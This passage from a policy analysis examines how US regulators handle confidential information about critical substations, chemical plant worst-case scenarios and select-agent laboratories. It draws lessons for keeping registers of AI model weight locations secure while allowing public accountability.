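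The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) called FERC's safeguards for nonpublic information "severely lacking". Officials had shared the study with industry for months before anyone reviewed whether it was classified. Wellinghoff said he thought it was unclassified because it came from public sources, and that he had wanted companies to fix the weaknesses.

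The Energy Department decided in August 2014 that the analysis was unclassified, partly because its scenarios were so unlikely. They assumed that all the relevant safety systems failed at the time of highest demand and that nobody could restore the lost substations. Even then, parts of the grid would have kept their power. Secrecy had kept the list from attackers, but it had also prevented outside engineers from criticizing the assumptions behind an alarming claim about the grid.

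Another reason officials didn't classify the study was that most utility staff lacked security clearances and couldn't have read it. A government that classified the locations of model weights would have the same trouble sharing them with the cloud companies and guards who protect the weights. But FERC's alternative, treating material as sensitive but unclassified, was hard to enforce in 2014. The Inspector General confirmed that there was apparently no penalty for people who disclosed such material after leaving federal service, or who had never worked in it. People who get this material from FERC now sign an agreement that mentions possible civil and criminal penalties.

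### A confidential list with an outside check

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces grid standards under FERC's supervision, drafted the new standard. FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) approved it that November under the name CIP-014. Owners of large transmission substations must identify which ones could destabilize the wider grid if disabled. An outside party verifies that assessment. The owner then studies the threats to each critical site and writes a security plan, which an outside party also reviews.

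Owners must make their reviewers keep all of this confidential, but FERC and NERC can inspect what they need to check compliance, as NERC explained in a later filing. The first version also required owners to keep the evidence at their own facilities, but regulators dropped that provision in 2022.

Owners have a financial reason to keep the list short, since every listed site needs a security plan. FERC had proposed letting government officials add or remove sites, but it dropped the idea and relied on its enforcement powers, including targeted audits, as it explained when it refused to reconsider the order (FERC, 2015). An owner can't hide a substation, so the outside reviewer can look at every site left off the list, an advantage that an auditor of model weights would lack.

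NERC doesn't publish detailed findings from its compliance checks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*. NERC has said that the industry is making progress, but the public has to take the results on trust.

### How often people attack the grid

The Department of Homeland Security counted 163 direct physical incidents in 2022, a record and 77 percent more than the year before, according to *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, a study of attacks on US infrastructure. Axios' *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (2023) gives a breakdown that adds up to the same total: 80 acts of vandalism, 57 reports of suspicious activity, 25 physical attacks and one case of sabotage. Only 26 of the 163, or about 16 percent, were attacks or sabotage.

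WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, counted 220 physical incidents there in 2024, up from 107 in 2023 (*State of the Interconnection 2025*, 2025). Most of the increase came from one company that reported many more minor incidents. The industry's threat-sharing center, which grades incidents separately, put far fewer than 1 percent of those in 2024 in its most serious class. Serious cases still occur, such as the attempted attack on a substation near Boulder City, Nevada, that police and the FBI investigated in February 2026. WaterISAC's *Incident Report* attributes it to a violent extremist.

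The attacks that have cut off power didn't require secret knowledge. In December 2022, gunfire at two North Carolina substations left about 45,000 people without electricity. Later that month, two men attacked substations in Washington state and caused at least $3 million in damage. Prosecutors said the men wanted to cut the power so they could burgle a business. Attacking any substation that served the business would have achieved that.

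To cause a much larger blackout, attackers need to know which sites matter most. In 2023 federal authorities charged two people, one of them the founder of a neo-Nazi group, with plotting to destroy energy infrastructure around Baltimore. According to prosecutors, the founder had shared public maps of substations and talked about how a few attacks might set off wider failures. Like the man who planned to bomb an Amazon data center in 2021, the plotters could easily find the sites, but they had to guess at the effects of attacking them. They might have learned those effects from the secret lists.

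After reports of attacks increased, FERC ordered NERC in December 2022 to evaluate whether the standard was working, according to NERC's *Project 2023-06 CIP-014 Risk Assessment Refinement*. FERC approved the resulting revision on September 10, 2026. FERC's *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026) credits it with "a consistent approach" to identifying critical sites, tighter deadlines and better verification. This suggests that owners had been making their secret lists in different ways for years.

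### Whether to name utilities that break the rules

Grid companies must also follow NERC's cybersecurity standards, and NERC can fine those that don't. For years it removed the company's name and sensitive details from the penalty notices it published. In January 2019 it announced a record $10 million penalty for 127 violations by an unnamed utility, which journalists identified within days.

When FERC (2019) asked for comments on a new approach, it said that the public had sent an unprecedented number of requests since 2018 for the hidden parts of these notices. FERC and NERC's *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019) proposed that each notice have a public cover letter naming the company, the standards it broke and the fine, while everything else stayed secret. In September 2020, a second staff paper concluded instead that NERC should file the notices entirely in secret.

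| | Company's name | What went wrong | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2019 proposal | Withheld | Published with cuts | Published |
| 2019 proposal | Published | Only the standards broken | Published |
| After the 2020 decision | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

People who had asked for more openness ended up with less than they had started with.

The Department of Energy (2019) generally supported the 2019 format, and one FERC commissioner welcomed it in a statement on a penalty case (FERC, 2019). Michael Mabee, a private citizen, also praised the move toward openness in comments on the campaign site Secure the Grid (2019), but he offered an alternative. The argument for naming companies is that customers, investors and state regulators can't press a company to improve if they don't know it broke the rules. Without names, they also can't tell whether NERC treats large and small companies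 alike.

Utilities replied that naming violators and listing the standards they broke would show hackers where to look, and might make companies less willing to report their own violations. Staff largely accepted the security argument in 2020. That argument is strong while a weakness remains open but much weaker once the company has fixed it, and regulators can check the repair before publishing. A delayed notice could still reveal a pattern of carelessness, which is presumably what customers most want to know about.

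Leaving out names would work even less well for AI developers. Hundreds of companies must follow the grid's cybersecurity standards, but only a handful train the most capable models, so readers could probably identify an "unnamed developer" from the date alone. An AI regulator would do better to publish the name and the fine after the developer fixes the problem, and keep the technical details secret.

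### What carries over to model weights, and what doesn't

FERC protects information about which sites are critical and how they could fail, but leaves their general location public. A similar rule for weights would leave a data center's location, owner and power use public while protecting which models are stored there and the details of locks, cameras and network limits. Auditors and researchers with a stated need could see more under an agreement.

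The location of model weights may also be easier to keep secret than the grid's weak points. Wellinghoff's staff could build their study from public sources because power flows according to physical laws. Nobody can calculate which company's model runs in a rented data hall, since that depends on a private contract.

FERC's protection covers only material that an agency receives or creates. Documents that FERC staff read at a company's office and never take away can't be designated for protection, although FERC has said it may still treat them as nonpublic. If officials only read registers of weights on the developer's premises, the law would need a separate rule requiring the inspectors to keep what they read confidential.

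The comparison with substations fails because model weights can be copied. A utility can concentrate its guards on the few substations whose failure would spread across the grid, and accept more risk at the rest. A developer can't protect weights from theft this way, because even its least important site may hold a complete copy. But a developer with a backup can recover from a fire by loading the model elsewhere, whereas a utility may wait more than a year for a replacement transformer.

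Substations also stay where they are, so a leaked list of critical ones would be useful to attackers for decades, and the owners could respond only with walls, guards and spare equipment. A developer whose list of storage sites leaked could move many copies of the weights within days. A developer could therefore name the buildings that used to hold a model after deleting every copy there, a kind of disclosure that would never suit the grid. Residents and auditors could check those claims against other records. The developer would first have to be sure it wasn't about to store its next model in the same building.

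## How the US discloses chemical plant hazards

When a chemical tank fails, most of the harm falls on the people next door, whereas a substation failure can cut power to people a hundred miles away. US law gives neighbors of chemical plants information that nobody gets about the electric grid. Since the late 1990s, officials have changed their minds several times about how much of that information to put online.

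### What plants have to file

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act require any plant that holds more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable chemicals to send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The program covers nearly 12,000 plants, according to EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. They include refineries, utilities, farm suppliers and food manufacturers.

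Each plan lists the plant's chemicals, its serious accidents in the past five years, how it tries to prevent accidents and how it would respond to one. It also contains an "off-site consequence analysis", better known as the worst-case scenario. For a toxic gas, the plant must assume that its largest tank empties in ten minutes, then calculate how far the gas could travel at a dangerous concentration and how many people live within that distance. A hypothetical plant might report a distance of four miles and 30,000 people living within it.

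Congress first gave communities a right to chemical information in 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Later accidents suggested that even workers knew too little. In 1994 an explosion at an Iowa fertilizer plant killed four employees and injured 18 other people. EPA investigators found that employees hadn't known many of the dangers of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer ingredient, according to testimony in the House Committee on Commerce's *Internet Posting of Chemical "Worst Case" Scenarios* (1999).

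EPA wanted the plans to be public because it didn't think regulation alone could make plants safe. It expected residents and local officials who understood the danger to press companies to reduce it, as the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) explains.

### The FBI's objection

EPA designed an electronic form so that it could put the plans on the internet. The FBI learned of this at a meeting in December 1997. It accepted that neighbors should see the worst-case estimates and suggested letting each affected community decide how to share them, but it objected to a national database that anyone in the world could search anonymously. After the plans were submitted, EPA counted 123 plants whose worst-case toxic release would put more than a million people at risk, a list that anyone with a searchable database could have produced in seconds.

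In November 1998 EPA agreed to leave the worst-case estimates off its website. But the Freedom of Information Act would have let anyone request the full database in electronic form and post it. EPA looked into a computer disk that nobody could copy, but the software was still in development.

At the House hearing in February 1999, Representative Sherrod Brown pointed out that the plans didn't include tank locations, security systems or ways of causing a release. The FBI cited a recent plot by Ku Klux Klan members to blow up a gas plant in Texas. The plot showed that some people wanted to attack such plants, but the plotters had chosen their target by 1997, two years before the first plans were due.

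In August 1999 Congress exempted the worst-case estimates from the Freedom of Information Act for at least a year. It also told the president to weigh the risk of terrorism against the safety benefits and then write rules for access. The rules that followed in August 2000 put paper copies in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors can read the copies and take notes, but can't photocopy or remove them.

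The limits were still in force in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information*. Anyone who shows government photo identification may see the estimates for up to ten plants anywhere in the country each calendar month. (A 2026 EPA document gives the limit as ten a year, but the regulation clearly sets it by month.) People who prove that they live or work in an area can also see the estimates for every plant that could affect it.

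At the limit of ten plants a month, one person would need 100 years to read the estimates for 12,000 plants. This makes it very hard to rank all the country's plants, but it doesn't stop someone from looking up a particular plant. Local officials may also tell the public the same figures, in speech or in writing, as long as they don't reproduce the layout of the plan or the database. The rules mainly restrict the compilation of figures, as the mosaic theory would suggest.

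### Who uses the reading rooms

EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, updated in November 2025, still lists reading rooms in most states. Visitors to most of EPA's own rooms need an appointment, and staff print the pages in advance.

EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* reports 36 visits to the 55 reading rooms from 2022 to 2024, an average of one a month across all of them. None of the state and local agencies that EPA contacted had recorded any visits. EPA thinks a separate right-to-know website has made most visits unnecessary. The rooms are also far from most plants, and residents have to know that they exist. The low number of visits therefore doesn't show whether the public is satisfied with the rooms or discouraged by them.

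People can also check online whether an address may lie in a plant's danger zone, without learning which plant. EPA assumes about 322 such inquiries a year.

### West, Texas, and the rules since

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, set off tons of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had filed a risk management plan, but it covered only ammonia gas because ammonium nitrate isn't on EPA's list. State and local officials had received a separate report of the ammonium nitrate, but the firefighters had too little training and information to recognize the danger.

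President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August, which led to a January 2017 rule that would have required plants to give basic hazard information within 45 days to anyone who asked. The Trump administration withdrew that requirement in 2019, before plants had to comply, arguing that gathering scattered public facts in one place could help terrorists and criminals.

The Biden administration restored the duty in 2024 in a narrower form. Only people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant could ask for the information, and the plant would keep a record of requests for five years. EPA chose that distance because 90 percent of the toxic worst-case distances were six miles or less. Plants don't have to comply until May 10, 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

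In March 2024 EPA also launched the Risk Management Public Data Tool, a website that mapped the plants and showed their chemicals, accident histories and emergency arrangements, but not their worst-case estimates. The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups asked EPA to remove it, citing security. EPA took it down in April 2025, according to The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). Within months, campaigners had added the plants to their own map, which also shows nearby schools and hospitals, according to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. An attacker could still use that map, so taking down the official one did little for security.

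In February 2026, before the six-mile right took effect, EPA proposed dropping it. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency would instead bring back the data tool without the map and let people search only by county or plant name. It was also considering shutting the tool permanently, though it had earlier warned that withholding the data might break the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to post records that people request repeatedly. The rollback was still a proposal in August, when the law firm Spencer Fane published *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

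Industry also complains about cost, which EPA put at $12.7 million a year for the 2024 information rules, a little over $1,000 per plant. Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, called the Biden changes as a whole "an egregious overreach" (Bennett-Steele, 2026, *Drummond praises EPA proposal to roll back Biden-era rule*). Another complaint is duplication, because residents can already ask their local emergency planning committee for some of this information. But the committees are an uneven substitute. In a 2023 survey, states reported 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status.

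Safety groups argue that people can't prepare for a danger they don't know about. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Moves to Redo Chemical Disasters Safety Protections* reports that chemical disasters between 2004 and 2020 killed 90 people and left more than 19,000 injured or needing medical treatment. A coalition that includes labor and health organizations told EPA that restoring the public data tool "will save lives", according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025).

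### Whether disclosure prevented accidents or helped attackers

Neither side of the debate over publishing worst-case estimates has strong evidence. In 2000 the government concluded that publication would probably reduce accidents, but it relied on an analogy with another program, under which EPA has published since the late 1980s how much toxic material individual plants release in normal operation. By 1999 reported releases had fallen by half, and plants that the press labeled the worst polluters had cut theirs faster than others. Critics replied that economic incentives and other regulations explained most of the decline. The plants labeled the worst polluters would also tend to improve more than average even without bad press, since one unusually high year can be enough to put a plant in that group.

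Plants reported 81 serious accidents in 2023, down from 147 in 2014, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. EPA cites this 45 percent fall as a sign that the older rules were working. The fall happened before the online data tool existed, so the tool can't have caused it, and nobody has shown that the reading rooms did. Research on disclosure supports a smaller benefit, that people who receive information before an emergency know better what to do.

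There is just as little evidence that disclosure helps attackers. EPA has cited a 2021 study of 84 deliberate acts against chemical and petrochemical sites, which found no terrorist attack on a North American plant since the 1970s, excluding pipelines and transport. One federal agency concluded in 2016 that someone had deliberately started the fire that led to the explosion in West, while another had left the cause open. Nobody has suggested that an arsonist there used government hazard data.

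In its 2026 proposal, EPA wrote that it knew of no new data linking the release of this information to crime, but it still wanted to remove the map for security reasons. The lack of attacks is weak evidence that publishing the worst-case estimates would be safe, because EPA has never put those estimates online in searchable form.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security*, restricting information might be the cheapest way to reduce the risk of terrorism, but it also makes plant owners less accountable. Neighbors have one less way to find out if owners are avoiding paying for better fences or safer chemicals.

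### The secret security program and the 2024 breach

Starting in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a separate program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, to protect chemical sites from attack. The program's files were secret. Together, the two programs divided information about a plant into four levels.

| Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Chemicals, accident history, emergency contacts | Anyone who files a request with EPA |
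| Whether an address may be in a danger zone | Anyone, online |
| Worst-case distance and population | Visitors to a reading room, within the limits |
| Alarms, barriers, weak points, security plans | Officials and plant staff with authorization |

The security files were incomplete even though they were secret. The company in West, Texas, had far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold but never reported it to DHS, which learned of the plant from the explosion.

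Plants sent their security files through an online system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that advises other organizations on network security. Between January 23 and 26, 2024, an intruder got into an Ivanti device that controlled remote access to the system. Days earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's products. The intruder installed a hidden tool for running commands and used it several times over two days, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*.

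The system held lists of chemicals and how plants stored them, assessments of each plant's vulnerabilities and the location of its security equipment, and plans describing alarms and barriers. It also held birth dates, some passport numbers and other personal details of people whom plants had submitted for terrorism checks. CISA warned that the intruder might have had access to all of this.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder got past the Ivanti device or copied anything. The files were encrypted, and CISA believes the intruder couldn't reach the keys. But it couldn't rule out theft, and it notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA has not named the intruder. It is also unclear whether the intruder wanted chemical files, because hackers were attacking Ivanti devices in many organizations that month.

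The breach therefore shows only that an outsider could reach the edge of a confidential government register, even one run by a cybersecurity agency. It doesn't show that the outsider read the register, or that secrecy made the register a more attractive target. Encryption is probably what protected the files, and it would have been just as useful against an intruder who was looking for them.

Congress had let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023, so at the time of the intrusion DHS was holding sensitive files for rules it could no longer enforce. CISA found the intrusion on January 26 but didn't officially notify the plants until June.

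CISA couldn't contact the people whose names had been submitted for terrorism checks because it had never collected their addresses, so it asked the plants to notify them. Collecting less data limited what a thief could learn, but it also made the victims harder to warn.

### What carries over to model weights

People near a chemical plant have a special claim to information because they bear the risk and can act on it, for example by learning the evacuation route, objecting to a new school nearby or asking the company to store less chlorine. Someone who lives beside a data center is in no more danger from a theft of model weights than someone on another continent. A six-mile rule would make sense for a data center's fuel tanks and noise, which figure in local disputes, but not for the models stored there.

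The reading-room limits would also work badly for weights. Ten entries a month is a tiny share of 12,000 plants, but it could cover every site where a developer keeps its best model if there are only three. An online tool that shows only whether an address is in a danger zone has a similar problem, because a user could try many addresses, trace the zone's edge and find the plant at its center. That hardly matters for a chemical plant, whose location is public, but the same kind of tool for weights could reveal which data center holds a model.

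The breach is most relevant to plans for a government register, such as the 2024 proposal for companies to report large computing clusters to the Commerce Department. If someone might have read such a list, developers would need to know quickly so they could move their weights. If the agency waited five months to warn them, a thief could use the list all that time. A law creating a register could require the agency to warn developers within a few days and to delete the entries if the program ended.

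## How the US registers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Congress let the chemical security program lapse in 2023, but the United States has run a similar confidential register for laboratories since 2003. The Federal Select Agent Program tracks a list of germs and toxins, called "select agents", that could do great harm to people, animals or crops. The list includes the organisms that cause anthrax, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program together. They know which laboratory holds which agent, and federal law bars them from giving that information to people who request it.

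### What laboratories have to report

An organization must register before holding a select agent. The application lists the agents, the people who will have access, the planned work and the rooms where it will happen, according to the 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, and registrations normally need renewing every three years. Laboratories must also keep an inventory of what they hold and get permission before sending an agent to anyone else. Officials approved 231 transfers in 2024.

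Most changes to the research or the rooms also need approval, and officials granted 960 amendments in 2024. That pace is suitable for pathogens stored in freezers. Prior approval would be unworkable for the copies of an AI model that answer users, since the servers holding them can change within a day, but it could work for archived copies.

Laboratories may give access only to people with a legitimate need, and the FBI checks each person against criminal, immigration and other databases. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance, or about 39 for each registered organization. The FBI's checks ruled out 18 people that year, seven of them for being in the country illegally. Such checks are unlikely to stop a trusted insider with a clean record. Congress passed the law behind the program in 2002, after anthrax sent through the mail killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins,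 an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, had sent it.

If an agent goes missing, the laboratory must promptly tell the program and the police. It must also report any release outside the containment area. When officials find that a release threatens public health, they must alert state and local health authorities and, if necessary, the public. An organization that breaks the rules can be fined up to $500,000.

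### Samples and copies

A thief who steals a living sample can grow more of it, much as a thief with one copy of a model's weights can make more copies. The owner may still have the original and so may not notice the theft.

An inventory of vials can reveal record-keeping errors, but it can't show that nobody took a small amount from one of them. Laboratories reported nine losses of select agents in 2024. One laboratory recovered its material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping problems, such as a sample that someone had used up without updating the list. Computers can provide stronger evidence because they can log every time someone reads a file, and the European code of practice asks developers for alerts when weights reach an unmanaged device.

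Select agents also differ from weights in that many occur in nature. Laboratories reported finding them in samples 1,484 times in 2024, mostly in samples from patients and animals. A closed model's weights exist only where the developer and its partners have put them, unless someone has already stolen them. A full list of storage sites would therefore be more useful to a thief than a full list of registered laboratories, because it would cover almost every source of the weights, while the laboratory list would leave out many sources of anthrax.

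### What the 2002 law keeps secret

The secrecy rule, subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, limits what federal agencies may release under the Freedom of Information Act.

| Information | May an agency release it on request? |
|---|---|
| Who has registered, where they are and which agents they hold | No |
| The national database, or any compilation showing individual sites | No |
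| The security measures at a particular site | No |
| Notices of theft, loss or release | No |
| Parts of inspection reports that identify a laboratory or its agents | Not if the agency finds that release would endanger public health or safety |
| General security policies, and statistics | The ban doesn't apply, so ordinary records law decides |

The rule covers the departments of Health and Human Services, Justice, Agriculture and Transportation, and any other federal agency that receives the information from them. It also covers agencies that hold select agents, and agencies that fund the work and get the information from a registered laboratory.

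Agencies can't use the rule to withhold anything from Congress, or from someone entitled to the information under another federal law or a treaty. The rule doesn't bind the laboratories or state governments. Its wording seems to leave federal officials free to disclose information on their own initiative. In 2015 CDC announced that it had suspended the Tulane National Primate Research Center in Louisiana, where a dangerous bacterium had escaped from a laboratory and infected monkeys. News outlets had already reported the escape.

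HHS's *SORN 09-20-0170*, a federal privacy notice, lists the register as unclassified. As with FERC's grid documents, officials can share entries with people who have no security clearance, including the laboratories' own staff.

### The yearly totals

Since June 2016 the Federal Select Agent Program has published an annual report that gives totals but doesn't name the laboratories. In the summer of 2026, the newest report on CDC's list covered 2024.

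| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organizations | 226 | 230 |
| People with access | 8,599 | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 197 | 196 |
| Reports of theft | 0 | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 8 | 9 |
| Reports of release | 215 | 273 |
| Workers who fell ill after a release | 1 | 0 |

Registered laboratories reported only 83 of the 273 releases. The other 190 came from organizations outside the register, such as hospital laboratories that can handle a patient's sample before learning what is in it. The jump in the total is therefore a poor guide to safety at the laboratories that the program inspects.

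The Federal Select Agent Program reported in June 2026 that it had issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days. It had met the target every time in the previous three years, and it blamed most of the delays on the government shutdown that fall.

Totals in the annual report can also identify individual laboratories. One table, which sorts laboratories by safety level and type of owner, shows that eight registered organizations may work at the highest level: five federal agencies' laboratories, two universities and one private nonprofit. People who follow the field can identify the nonprofit because an institute in Texas advertises its laboratory as the country's only privately owned one at that level. The table also shows that all eight organizations have registered for "Tier 1" agents, the ones officials consider most dangerous if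 misused. Readers can therefore work out that the Texas institute is registered for these agents, even though the law forbids agencies to release that kind of fact about a particular laboratory.

### The lapses of 2014 and what officials withheld

In 2014 CDC had accidents with anthrax, Ebola and bird flu in its own laboratories, and workers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found forgotten vials of smallpox. In May 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that an Army laboratory in Utah had mistakenly shipped live anthrax, which should have been killed first, to laboratories across the country and a base in South Korea.

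That same month, USA Today and its sister outlets published an investigation of laboratory safety, carried in Virginia by 13News Now as *Inside America's secretive biolabs*. The reporters had obtained more than 20,000 pages of records, mostly by asking laboratories directly. They found that regulators had cited more than 100 laboratories for serious safety or security failings since 2003. CDC had referred 79 for possible penalties, and 19 of those had paid fines totaling more than $2.4 million. Regulators had expelled two laboratories from the program and suspended five, but refused to name them, citing the 2002 law. The Department of Agriculture released a spreadsheet of its enforcement actions with the laboratories' names, the violations and the dates blacked out.

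Some of this secrecy was easy to get around. Officials would say only that an "Arizona research university" had agreed to pay $165,000 over poor inventories and inadequate safety procedures. Reporters identified it as Northern Arizona University, and the laboratory's director discussed the case with them. The University of Hawaii refused to release its records, citing the 2002 law, which doesn't apply to it. The university accidentally confirmed in a filing defending the refusal that it was in a special program for troubled laboratories.

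The Army laboratory in Utah is the best argument against withholding names. In 2007, CDC referred it for possible penalties because it had failed to kill anthrax samples properly and ignored tests that showed the failure, according to a USA Today story summarized in CIDRAP's *CDC to review lab safety; DoD paints anthrax leaks as system failure*. Eight years later, the laboratories receiving its samples had no public record that would have warned them.

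CDC was also in the awkward position of regulating other laboratories while running its own. In 2016, after a records request from USA Today, it admitted that its laboratories had been through the penalty process six times since 2003. In three of those cases, staff sent agents they hadn't properly killed to places not approved to receive them, according to CBS News' *CDC labs cited for mishandled bioterror germs*. CIDRAP's *Bioterror Scan for May 11, 2016* (2016) reports that Richard Ebright, a biosafety expert at Rutgers University, saw "no security rationale" for hiding the names of suspended laboratories.

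Auditors had raised similar concerns. The health department's inspector general faulted security at CDC's laboratories in reports from 2008, 2009 and 2010, according to Security Magazine's *CDC Bioterror Labs Cited for Security Flaws*. Zimmer's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* reports that in October 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, criticized safety at the laboratories and the program's lack of independence. The office had also warned since 2007 that no single agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had, or where they were. The program covers only those that hold listed agents.

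CDC said in its defense that it had to weigh openness against the risk of informing someone who wanted to do harm. Its supporters can also point to the program's safety record. By the program's account, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no workers since 2003 and caused no reported illness among the public. Fifteen workers caught infections between 2006 and 2013. The record may reflect good regulation or, as some critics suggested in 2015, luck.

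### What the secrecy still protects

Universities routinely publish research on select agents under their own names, and the USA Today reporters identified more than 200 high-containment laboratories. Independent researchers have since counted 3,625 worldwide, including 110 at the highest level, according to *Study Finds 3,625 High-Containment Biolabs Worldwide*, a post on the campaigning blog Focal Points about a study in the *Journal of Public Health*. The researchers found detailed locations and pathogen information for only 955 (about 27 percent) of the 3,515 laboratories at the second-highest level.

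So the rule gives little protection to a famous laboratory and more to a small one that has never sought attention. It also keeps the public from seeing the complete list of registered laboratories, the contents of particular freezers, and the details of locks and alarms. Laboratories agree that some of this information needs protecting, and the program tells them not to reveal where they keep keys and codes.

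There is much less reason to keep secret the names of laboratories that broke the rules, at least once they have fixed the problem, as with the utilities that NERC fined. NIH, which funds much of the country's medical research, currently requires the institutions it supports to report serious accidents with genetically modified organisms, and the public can get those reports under the Freedom of Information Act, according to NIH (2026). The same university might therefore have one accident report that anyone can request and another that the government must withhold.

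### Testing the same design on weights

A register of model weights built on this design would publish the number of registered sites and inspections, and incidents by type. Suppose five developers had to register, and the yearly report listed 40 sites, 25 inspections and one theft of weights. Reporters would call all five companies. Four could truthfully deny the theft, and the fifth would have to lie or decline to comment. This approach would not work with 230 laboratories.

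Developers could also learn about each other from the totals. If a sixth company registered and the number of sites rose from 40 to 52, its rivals could guess that it had about 12. If only two companies had to register, each could subtract its own figures from the totals and know the other's exactly.

None of this would reveal which buildings hold the weights, but a breakdown by location could. A line showing one registered site in Indiana, for example, would probably point to the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic there. The safest report would give national totals and avoid tables like the one that sorts laboratories by safety level and owner. It could give the number of sites as a range, such as 25 to 50, with little loss to the public.

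Thefts should not be reported as a range, because "0 to 5" could mean either a year without thefts or a disaster. Exact numbers would probably expose the company, but the public has a strong interest in knowing that someone has stolen a powerful model, and the thief already has the weights. Regulators could leave a theft out of the count until the company has fixed the weakness that allowed it.

Even exact totals can miss the most important failures. An annual report would have counted the Army laboratory's 2007 referral as one case among several, without showing that the problem continued. A count of sites where inspectors found the same failing twice would have been more useful, and it would give a thief almost no useful information. For AI model weights, inspectors might repeatedly find unlisted copies on a developer's servers.

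Outsiders would also find it harder to check a register of weights. Reporters uncovered many of the laboratories' problems through records from public universities, which state law often requires to answer requests. AI developers are private companies and can refuse. In 2022 Congress made an exception to the secrecy for federal laboratories. The health secretary must now tell two congressional committees which laboratory had a theft, loss or release within 72 hours of learning about it, and report on the response within another 14 days. If a similar rule covered developers, a few elected officials would know which companies were behind the numbers in the public report, and could ask why if one company kept appearing.
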